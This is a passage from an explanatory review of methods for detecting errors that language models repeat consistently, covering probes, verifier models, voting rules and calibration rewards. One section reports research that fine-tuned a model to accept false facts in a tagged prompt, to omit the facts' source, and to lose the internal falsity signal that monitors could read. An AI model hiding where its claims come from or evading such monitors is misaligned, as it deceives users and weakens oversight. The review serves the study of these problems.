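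Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, use the lost information. As with semantic entropy, they sample several answers and group them by meaning. They then compute an energy for each group:

U = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ zᵢₜ

The first sum runs over the answers in the group and the second over the tokens in each answer. Here n is the total number of samples, Tᵢ is the length of answer i in tokens, and zᵢₜ is the raw score of its t-th token. If all the samples agree, U is the average raw score with its sign reversed. Lower energy counts as higher confidence, so a one-token answer with a score of 20 (energy −20) would count as more confident than one with a score of 8 (energy −8).

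Research on image classifiers and other networks suggests this might help, because they tend to give higher raw scores to inputs that resemble their training data. A model might therefore give a higher score to a fact it saw many times than to an answer it learned from little text, even if it repeats both every time it is asked.

Ma and colleagues tested two models on TriviaQA and on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese. The table covers only questions where all the sampled answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is always zero for these questions, so its AUROC is 0.5.

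| Model | Questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC, semantic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 25% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 14% | 0.658 |

The raw scores contain some information about unanimous errors, but with an average AUROC of 0.63, they still misrank more than a third of pairs. The comparison omits token probability, which can also differ between two unanimous answers and did slightly better than chance on the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues tested. Some of the gain over semantic entropy may therefore come from information already in the token probabilities.

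Popular myths are likely to be the hardest case for this method. If low energy reflects plenty of training on similar text, a myth that the training text repeats thousands of times should have low energy too. Ma and colleagues raise the separate concern that standard training doesn't fix the size of the raw scores. The scores behave like a measure of familiarity only because of side effects of how developers initialize and regularize the network.

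### Right answers that the model almost never gives

A model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, contain far more information than the scores of the tokens it writes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether these activations contain facts that the model fails to state. They consider every pair of one right and one plausible wrong answer to a question, and define knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The scores can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability of an answer, or from a probe on its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the score from its activations ranks answers better than any score based on its outputs.

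The study tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered every question 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, and a second model graded the answers. The probe was a linear classifier trained on other questions, with answers labeled correct or incorrect. It ranked answers better than the best output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its advantage averaged 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama-3-8B to 57 percent for Gemma-2-9B.

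One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples. The probe nevertheless ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, above every version of "BMW".

On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list by hand, and on 9 percent of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. More sampling is a poor way to reach these answers. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2 percent with greedy decoding to 23.7 percent, while a majority vote reached 22.0 percent. If the right answer had always been on the list, choosing the probe's top-ranked answer would have reached 32.0 percent.

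This is the clearest evidence that a model can consistently produce a falsehood while its activations favour the truth. The evidence is weaker for completely stable errors, because a random score is more likely to rank the right answer first when there are fewer wrong answers. It would do so about once in a hundred times against a hundred different wrong answers, but half the time against a single wrong answer that the model always gives.

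### A confidence signal that shares the model's mistakes

Researchers can also probe for the model's own assessment of its answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares this to recall and recognition in people, who may fail to recall a name but still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Similarly, a model that has finished an answer can process the question and answer together, which is a different calculation from producing the answer one token at a time.

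They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions with greedy decoding and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and had it answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5 percent to 79.2 percent. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so the model must have used information that had not determined its first answer.

A linear probe on the activations at the line break right after the answer predicted whether the model would go on to accept that answer, with an AUROC of 0.986 overall and 0.958 among wrong answers. The best combination of token probability, stated confidence and actual correctness reached 0.908 overall and 0.715 among wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues also corrupted the information about the answer and found that restoring the activations at the line break could recover the model's ability to detect errors, which suggests that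 the model uses this signal.

But the probe predicts the model's verdict, which was often wrong. The model accepted 98 percent of its right answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones, so even a near-perfect probe would miss about two thirds of the errors. The model was better at rejecting wrong answers the researchers supplied, including plausible ones, than its own. That makes sense if its own mistakes fit better with the rest of what it has learned.

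The activations revealed much less about whether the model could correct a mistake. Among wrong answers that the model changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.614. Stated confidence and the other outward signals did no better than chance.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports the same conclusion for multiple-choice questions. Activations just before the answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. Once the analysis controlled for two measures of confidence, any remaining information about correctness did not help predict when the model would abstain. Both studies suggest that a model acts on its confidence, which may be as high for a stable false belief as for a true one. Probes trained on correctness labels do better on such errors, averaging 0.81 in Tan's experiments,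 but the labels add knowledge from outside the model.

### Looking for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search, a method meant to find what a model takes to be true without using labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and records the model's activations for each. It then subtracts the average "yes" activation from the activation for each "yes" statement, and does the same for the "no" statements, so that a probe trained on the activations can't simply learn which word came last.

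The probe maps each set of activations to a number between 0 and 1, which should represent the probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ is the number for "yes" and p⁻ the number for "no", training minimizes the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes values near 0.5. Two values of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01.

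Across ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one option, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. The most relevant test used prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions, which make a model more likely to continue with wrong answers. These prompts lowered the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, so it was detecting something that the misleading prompts had not changed.

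It is harder to establish whether that something is truth. Any rule that picks one side of each question satisfies both conditions, as long as the probe can read the rule from the activations. For instance, a probe that detects what most people would say could give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" on the Great Wall question, with zero loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a related objection. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, and the method then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, which isn't guaranteed.

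Accuracy on ordinary questions can't settle this, because popular opinion is usually right about them. Truth and popular opinion differ on misconceptions, but none of the ten datasets is a collection of myths. They mostly cover tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting news by topic and completing stories.

The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 throughout a consistent probe's outputs leaves its loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both readings and reported the better one, which requires an answer key. They also describe a way to choose without labels, using statements joined with "and".

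### Training a model to accept falsehoods

All these internal methods assume that a model which repeats a falsehood still represents it differently from a truth. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model for which this assumption may fail. They wanted it to accept any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt, because safety researchers sometimes need to test how a model behaves when it believes something false. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on almost 500,000 synthetic articles, textbook passages and other documents, each preceded by a tag containing its fact. Most of the documents treated a false statement as true.

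The model learned to accept tagged facts that had not appeared in training. In one example, the tagged fact was that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When the user asked how old the company was, the model subtracted 1995 from 2023 and answered 28, without mentioning the tag.

To test whether the model still represented such statements as false, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they point towards. They counted how many of the top ten words at each position were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Right after a false fact in the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 of these words, compared with 0.007 after a true fact. The trained model averaged 0.013 after false facts and 0.010 after true ones. These figures are average word counts and don't measure how certain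 the model was that a fact was false.

One possible explanation is that training rearranged the activations so that the lens, fitted to the original model, could no longer read them. Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model, but the readings for true and false facts in the tag still differed by no more than 0.004. They also put another set of false statements into the prompt, with and without the tag.

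| Model | Falsity words, inside the tag | Falsity words, no tag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.46 | 1.74 |
| Trained models | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.31 to 0.34 |

The lens can still pick up falsity in the trained models when the tag is absent, so the near-zero readings inside the tag aren't explained by the lens failing. But the reading also fell by about four fifths without the tag, where the models had no reason to accept the statements. Training therefore weakened this signal in general, as well as removing it for tagged facts. A trained model could also represent falsity in some form that doesn't point towards any of the listed words.

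The trained model's behaviour suggests that training changed more than the reading. The model used tagged facts in estimates and in reasoning about their consequences, often nearly as much as models trained on a single false fact. When a user objected twice and cited authoritative sources, the original model still asserted the false fact in 0.6 percent of conversations and the trained model in 47 percent. However, the reading didn't predict which facts the trained model would defend (correlation 0.03). After a further round of reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so the model was less likely to defend facts with a higher falsity reading. That round rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag, and Sutradhar and Roger caution that it may have taught the model to omit the fact's source without strengthening its belief in the fact.

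They use "belief" to mean that a model behaves as if a fact were true. By that standard, the belief changed only while the tag was present. They chose the training settings so that the model would not assert the false facts without the tag. The same weights can therefore produce either the true answer or the false one, depending on the prompt, and a test that always included the tag would make the false belief look stable.

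A falsehood could be harder to detect if a model learns it without any internal tag marking it as false. When Sutradhar and Roger trained separate models on one false fact each, the falsity reading for that fact was 0.006, about the same as the original model's reading for true facts. The same models still averaged 0.324 on one another's false facts, so each had lost the signal mainly for the falsehood it had learned. If pre-training on a popular myth has the same effect, a monitor relying on this signal would miss the myth. The experiments used only implanted facts, so that remains to be tested.

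## Other models as a check

A model that has fully absorbed a falsehood may show no internal sign of it, but a model with different training may have learned the truth. If the first model says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and a second says it is not, the disagreement exposes an error that more samples from the first would only have repeated. The check misses the error if both models have learned the same myth, so a second model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first's.

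Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a simple measure of how far two models' errors coincide. Take the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and compare it with the share expected if their errors were unrelated:

error correlation = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

If two models are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on a 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, share of yes-or-no questions. If the observed share is 0.84, their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The table shows how much evidence agreement between two such models provides that their shared answer is correct.

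| Error correlation | First model's errors that the second repeats | Error rate when the two agree | Right answers that the second disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 10.5% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 17.4% | 5% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 0% |

If the models' errors are unrelated, keeping only the answers on which they agree cuts the error rate from 20 percent to about 6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the rate falls only to 14 percent. The check works better on open questions, where two wrong answers can differ, so an error gets through only if both models give the same wrong answer.

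### A second model reads the answer

Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the stable errors of two models from different companies. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The researchers used this difference to build a cross-model probe, which works in four steps.

1. The original model answers the question, and a probe on its activations gives the answer an error score.
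2. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer. It writes nothing, so this takes a single pass through the network.
3. Another probe, trained on the verifier's activations, gives the answer its own error score.
4. The final score is (1 − λ) × the original model's score + λ × the verifier's score. The weight λ is whichever value works best on held-out questions.

Both probes learn from correctness labels. The verifier was Qwen2.5-14B for three other models and Llama-3.1-70B for Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two datasets.

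| Probe trained on | Type of error | Original model's probe | With the verifier added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | Self-consistent | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| The same dataset | Inconsistent | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| The other dataset | Self-consistent | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| The other dataset | Inconsistent | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The verifier improved detection of self-consistent errors in every case, and the average gain was about twice as large as for inconsistent errors. Self-consistent errors were still harder to detect.

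Tan and colleagues also tried four other verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, where its own probe scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Family | Weight λ | Verifier's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Different | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Different | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

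Even the small verifiers helped, although their probes did slightly worse alone than the original model's. At each size, the model from the other family helped more. Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better than Qwen2.5-14B, which reached 0.840 in the main experiment, but differences this small on one dataset could be due to chance. Size had a larger effect. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave the original model's probe zero weight, probably because the larger model could answer more of the questions correctly. A developer who can run a model that large could also just ask it the question, but the experiments did not include that comparison.

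Some of the gain may come from recognising difficult questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations recorded after a model had processed only the question. For most of the models they tested, another model's activations predicted whether the model's answer would be correct about as well as its own did. They attribute this to overlap between models, since pairs were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions. On the factual questions that only one of the two got right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent, but they had no advantage in mathematics. Tan's verifiers had more information because they also processed the answer. But a probe that mainly detects difficulty would miss a shared myth, because the question is not difficult for either model.

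### Which answers get a second opinion

Many commercial models don't expose their activations, but anyone can compare their answers. *SAC3*, the source of the rewording test, also compared a model's answers with those of a second model. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) studied how much such a comparison adds and how to do it with less computation.

They sample ten answers from each model at a temperature of 1 and compute two scores. The self score is 1 minus the average degree to which the original model's answers entail one another. The cross score compares the original model's answers with the verifier's in the same way. If the original model says "yes" ten times about the Wall and the verifier says "no" ten times, the self score is about 0 and the cross score about 1. Both scores are about 0 for the capital of France, and also for the Wall if the verifier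 believes the myth.

Xue and colleagues trained a neural network with correctness labels to predict errors from the full table of entailments between the original model's samples, to find out how much information those samples contain. The best existing detectors did almost as well as the network, so a better formula for self-consistency would probably add little. Adding the verifier's answers improved the network's predictions, even when the verifier was weaker than the original model. A weighted average of the self and cross scores did nearly as well as the network.

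Sampling from a verifier with 70 billion parameters takes about ten times as much compute as sampling from a model with 7 billion, so Xue and colleagues call the verifier only for some questions.

1. If the self score is below a threshold t₁, accept the answer without calling the verifier.
2. If the self score is above a higher threshold t*, reject the answer, again without calling it.
3. If the score is in between, sample ten answers from the verifier and accept the original answer only if the cross score is low enough.

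The first step accepts the errors that self-consistency cannot detect. Ten matching false answers about the Wall have the lowest possible self score, so the rule accepts them without checking them against the other model, which might have given a different answer. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a very low score makes a correct answer likely but doesn't guarantee it.

The rule catches unanimous errors only if t₁ is zero or close to it. Xue and colleagues choose the thresholds on labelled questions, so t₁ could be lower if many of those questions produce stable errors. In their experiments with Llama-3-70B as the verifier, they had to call the verifier on 72 to 86.5 percent of questions, depending on the dataset, to get 95 percent of the possible improvement in AUROC. Many of the useful calls must therefore have been outside a narrow band of uncertain answers, though the results do not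 show how many were for unanimous answers.

A developer worried about stable errors could do the opposite: reject scattered answers and send the unanimous ones to the verifier. In the earlier example, 780 of 1,000 questions got unanimous answers, and 150 of those answers were wrong. If the verifier disputes 15 percent of the right answers and repeats 10 percent of the errors, users see about 550 answers, of which 3 percent are wrong. If it instead repeats half of the errors, users see about 610 answers, of which 12 percent are wrong. In both cases, the developer has to call the verifier on 78 percent of the questions.

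### How often models share mistakes

Larger studies seem to contradict the 9.6 percent overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same option on questions that both got wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, the average across pairs was 60 percent. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the average was 42 percent, and random choice would give about 13 percent.

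Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same architecture. Accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a stricter measure. Their version of the correlation formula uses the probability that two models choose the same option, so different wrong answers count as disagreement. If both models give the right option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions, the agreement expected by chance is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 0.52. Observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a score of 0.25. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

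Not all of the agreement in these figures reflects shared false beliefs. Models that err independently will agree more often than random choice would predict, because models choose some wrong options more often than others. If one wrong option accounts for 70 percent of each model's mistaken answers and two others account for 15 percent each, two such models will agree about 54 percent of the time when both are wrong. Faulty answer keys also inflate agreement, especially between accurate models. For example, if two strong models are both wrong on 40 questions and give the same wrong answer on 20 of them, their agreement is 50 percent. If the key is wrong on another 20 questions that both answer correctly, their measured agreement rises to 67 percent.

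The studies also measure different things.

| Study | Questions included | What counts as overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Those on which Qwen2.5-14B makes a self-consistent error | Llama-3.1-70B consistently makes the same error | 9.6% |
| Kim, Garg and colleagues | Those that both models get wrong | Both choose the same wrong option | 60% and 42% |
| Ashuach and colleagues | All factual questions | Both are right or both are wrong | About 80% |

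The two figures can both be true of the same two models, because the 9.6 percent also covers questions that the second model answers correctly, while the 60 percent covers only questions it gets wrong. Suppose Qwen makes 100 stable errors and Llama answers 70 of those questions correctly. If Llama gives the same wrong answer as Qwen on 60 percent of the other 30, the models share 18 errors. If Llama repeats half of those in every sample, the overlap by Tan's definition is 9 percent.

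The 9.6 percent also underestimates how many errors a second model would miss. In this example, a check that took one answer from Llama would miss most of the 18 shared errors, including many that Llama does not repeat every time. Llama-3.1-70B is five times the size of the model it was compared with, so it probably knew many facts that Qwen did not. The errors of two equally strong models may overlap more. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, but if overlap has kept rising with accuracy, those models are less useful as checks on one another than the 9.6 percent suggests.

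Shared mistakes also affect models that grade answers without an answer key. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. Goel's group found that Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. All nine judges they tested favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after they controlled for accuracy.

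### Polling many models

Polling a larger group of models may not help. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that none of five voting rules consistently beat a single answer. They polled five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, taking 25 answers from each to every question. The questions were yes-or-no or true-or-false and covered reading-style facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. On the questions about future events, every method was close to chance.

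On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, individual models averaged between 10 and 28 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The exam's creators had kept questions that leading models of the time got wrong. If models' errors were unrelated, questions chosen because some models failed them would not be unusually hard for others. The low scores therefore suggest that models tend to share mistakes, but they are weak evidence of how well polling works on questions that weren't selected this way.

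Two-option questions are arguably the least favourable setting for cancelling errors, because every wrong vote goes to the same answer instead of scattering, though Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable setting for polling. Some of the scores are also hard to explain. Majority voting lowered three models' accuracy on the common-sense questions by about 23 points each, yet changing the temperature altered the most common answer in only 1.5 percent of cases there. When answers are that stable, a vote should score about the same as a single answer, so the drop may come from a difference in how the software read or counted the answers.

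Models also had to choose A, B, C or D in response to strings of random characters, and some pairs still agreed more than chance would predict, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this agreement, but a shared preference for certain letters could. Such a preference would matter less for open questions.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) show how badly voting does when models share an error. They polled four strong models from different families on about 110,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The vote was right 89.3 percent of the time, slightly less often than the best single model (91.0 percent). On about an eighth of the questions, at least two models chose the same wrong option, and the vote was right on only 17 percent of those.

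Their alternative gives better models more weight. With K options, a model with accuracy x gets a weight of ln[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)]. On four-option questions, a model that is right 90 percent of the time gets 3.3 and one that is right 60 percent of the time gets 1.5, so the better model can outvote two of the weaker ones. Ai and colleagues estimated the accuracies from how often the models agreed, without using an answer key. This raised accuracy to 90.4 percent overall and to 25 percent on the questions with a shared error. However, models that make the same mistakes also agree often, so the method can overestimate their accuracy.

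*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) collected probability estimates from 15 models on 254 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets. It argues that a crowd's value depends on which models are in it, how they are asked and how their answers are combined. It also distinguishes models whose errors are weakly correlated from models that merely give different estimates. Fifteen models could give different probabilities that are all too high, and averaging them would not remove the shared error.

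### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a voting rule designed for cases in which most voters are wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule selects the answer that is "more popular than people predict".

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but suppose 80 percent of people say yes and predict that 95 percent of others will too. The remaining 20 percent know the right answer and know that the mistake is common, so they predict that 80 percent will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80, or 92 percent, which is higher than the 80 percent it received. "No" received 20 percent against a predicted 8 percent, so the rule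 selects "no" even though most people said yes.

According to MIT, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote in tests on people, which covered subjects such as state capitals, general knowledge and medical diagnosis. It works when some people know the truth and expect others to get it wrong. It can't correct an error that every voter shares, because an answer with 100 percent of the votes can't be less popular than predicted. To correct a model's unanimous error, the rule therefore needs votes from at least one other model that answers correctly.

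Tests on language models have been mostly discouraging. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked each model what percentage of language models would answer yes. The models predicted one another's answers much better than they identified the truth, and the rule brought no consistent gain. On the 35 expert questions, choosing the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80 percent of the time. But the models were wrong on most of those questions, so reversing almost any method would have scored well, and the result doesn't show that the rule is especially misleading. An appendix, however, describes large gains from the rule on the same questions. When the researchers applied the rule to each model's own samples, its accuracy stayed within about five points of a majority vote.

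Ai and colleagues tested a version that estimates predictions from how often each pair of models gives the same answers across the whole dataset, instead of asking for them. On MMLU, this version did worse than a majority vote in all 16 groups of four models. On UltraFeedback, where the task is to pick the better of two responses, it beat the majority vote in 15 of the 16 groups, by up to about three points, but this task tests preferences rather than factual knowledge.

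Ai and colleagues also prove that, on average, a majority vote gives the right answer a larger lead than the surprisingly popular rule does. The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent given the right answer, and that every model does at least as well as guessing. These assumptions exclude shared misconceptions, which are the reason for using the surprisingly popular rule. They extend the result to questions of varying difficulty, but models can share a misconception about a question that isn't difficult.

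Neither group tested the rule on a collection of popular myths, where it has the best chance of working. A model that correctly answers that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon was probably also trained on text saying that many people think it is, so it could predict the mistake. A test on TruthfulQA could compare the rule with a majority vote on questions where some models repeat the myth and others reject it.

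## Documents, answer labels and proofs as sources of truth

If every available model repeats a myth, only evidence from outside the models can expose it, such as an answer label, a document or a proof that software can check. All of these take money or effort to obtain, all can be wrong, and for many questions at least one is unavailable.

### Adding a thousand labels to agreement

Labels are expensive in bulk, so it matters how few a developer needs. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, trained models to predict their own accuracy before answering. Their method, EliCal, adds a small output layer, or confidence head, that reads the question and produces a score, ideally between 0 and 1. EliCal trains the head and a small set of adapter weights in two stages and keeps the original model fixed.

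1. The model answers each of about 568,000 questions once with greedy decoding and twenty times at a temperature of 1. The head learns to predict the share of samples that agree with the greedy answer.
2. For 1,000 of those questions, the head learns to predict the share of right answers instead, which requires an answer key.

Suppose a model always says the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Its target is 1 in the first stage, but 0 in the second if the question is also among the 1,000. The first stage needs computation but no labels, and two samples per question worked about as well as twenty.

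The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the five question sets used in training. The average weights each set by its number of test questions.

| Test set | Agreement alone | 1,000 labels alone | Both | About 560,000 labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.862 | 0.688 | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Natural Questions | 0.779 | 0.722 | 0.824 | 0.849 |
| HotpotQA | 0.773 | 0.743 | 0.845 | 0.856 |
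| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.544 | 0.762 | 0.821 | 0.840 |
| ParaRel | 0.621 | 0.786 | 0.843 | 0.881 |
| Average | 0.712 | 0.734 | 0.844 | 0.862 |

Agreement alone is about as useful as 1,000 labels alone. Together they come within two points of a head trained on more than 500 times as many labels.

### What the labels taught the model

About 70 percent of the average gain from adding labels to agreement comes from 2WikiMultihopQA, and another 13 percent from ParaRel. The labels added little on TriviaQA. Measuring agreement among twenty samples directly, with no trained head, scored 0.902 there, higher than any trained version.

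On 2WikiMultihopQA, direct agreement scored only 0.554, so the model's samples agreed almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Many of its errors there must repeat, at least in the loose sense. The head reads only the question, so it may have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get right. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the labels taught the head to recognise those errors.

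Close to half of the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA compare two named things, such as which of two films came out first, and a guess is right about half the time. Most of the others require a chain of facts, such as who the mother of a film's director was, and a guess is almost always wrong. If half the questions were comparisons that the model got right 55 percent of the time, and half were chains that it got right 10 percent of the time, overall accuracy would be 32.5 percent, close to the 31.5 percent that Ni and colleagues measured. A head that recognised only the type of question would then have an AUROC of 0.76, the same as the head trained on 1,000 labels alone, even though it could not distinguish true from false answers to questions of the same type.

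ParaRel's questions come from templates, so a head could also learn that the model does better on one template than another. Two other results fit this explanation. The head trained only on labels did worse than EliCal on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, even with all 560,000 labels, which would be expected if labels mostly teach patterns specific to a question set. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, direct agreement beat EliCal on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so EliCal's higher average came almost entirely from 2WikiMultihopQA.

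The explanation is still a guess. The published tables don't separate the types of question or give a score for unanimous answers alone, which would directly test whether labels expose self-consistent errors. A thousand labels is also a small number for that purpose. If one training question in a hundred concerned a popular myth, the labelled set would contain about ten of them. The head would have to learn to recognise myths from those ten, and it might then assign low confidence to every question that resembles one, including those the model answers correctly.

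These results are compatible with Asaria and colleagues' finding that abstention training worked about as well with token probability as with labels. They had only 700 development questions and never combined the two signals. In the EliCal results, a small number of labels alone is also about as good as agreement alone. The test by Asaria and colleagues was also less sensitive. The smallest Qwen model answered about 56 of the 700 test questions, so the gap between its two error rates was roughly two answers.

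### Rewards scored against an answer key

Labels can also determine the reward in reinforcement learning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer and then state its confidence as a number q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for bad forecasts. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]. This is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². A model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right.

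For the Great Wall question, "yes" with 95 percent confidence scores −0.90, and "yes" with 5 percent confidence scores almost 0. Even if every sample repeats the myth, the less confident samples score higher, so training lowers the model's confidence. FISCORE's confidence reward has the opposite effect, because "sure" scores higher whenever the samples agree.

A logarithmic penalty also encourages accurate confidence, but it has no upper limit and can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest guess. An honest fifty-fifty guess would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would get 0. Under the Brier version, the wrong answer would still get 0, but the guess would have an expected reward of 0.25.

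Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each accompanied by eight paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They compared the trained model with one trained the ordinary way, which rewards only correctness. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| | Correctness reward | Correctness and confidence reward |
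|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC of stated confidence, HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, six other tests | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other tests | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC of stated confidence, six other tests | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The improvement carried over to tests such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA, though the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. In training, the paragraph the model needed was often missing, which was a clue that its answer might be wrong, but popular myths come with no such clue. The results also don't distinguish errors that repeat from errors that vary, so it is unclear how much the reward helps with myths that were not in the training questions.

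*Honesty over Accuracy* instead encourages abstention with a method called Reinforced Hesitation, which deducts a penalty λ for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention. On logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, a small Qwen model trained with no penalty got about 15 percent wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, it got less than 2 percent wrong, and it abstained on 60 to 95 percent of the hard puzzles but only 5 to 10 percent of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

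Results on harder problems from the MATH dataset show the downside of the caution. The share of right answers in the last row is calculated from the other published figures.

| Penalty λ | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% |

Raising the penalty for errors from 0 to 1 lost about one right answer for every five errors prevented, while raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each further error prevented. Whether a higher penalty is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. The paper also trained a model to state its confidence, as Damani's group did, and applied a threshold to that confidence. The abstention reward did equally well when errors carried no penalty and better when they did.

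For a fully stable false answer, though, a confidence reward may have an advantage. The abstention reward changes nothing until at least one sample abstains, but stated confidence can vary a little from sample to sample, and training can use the resulting differences in reward.

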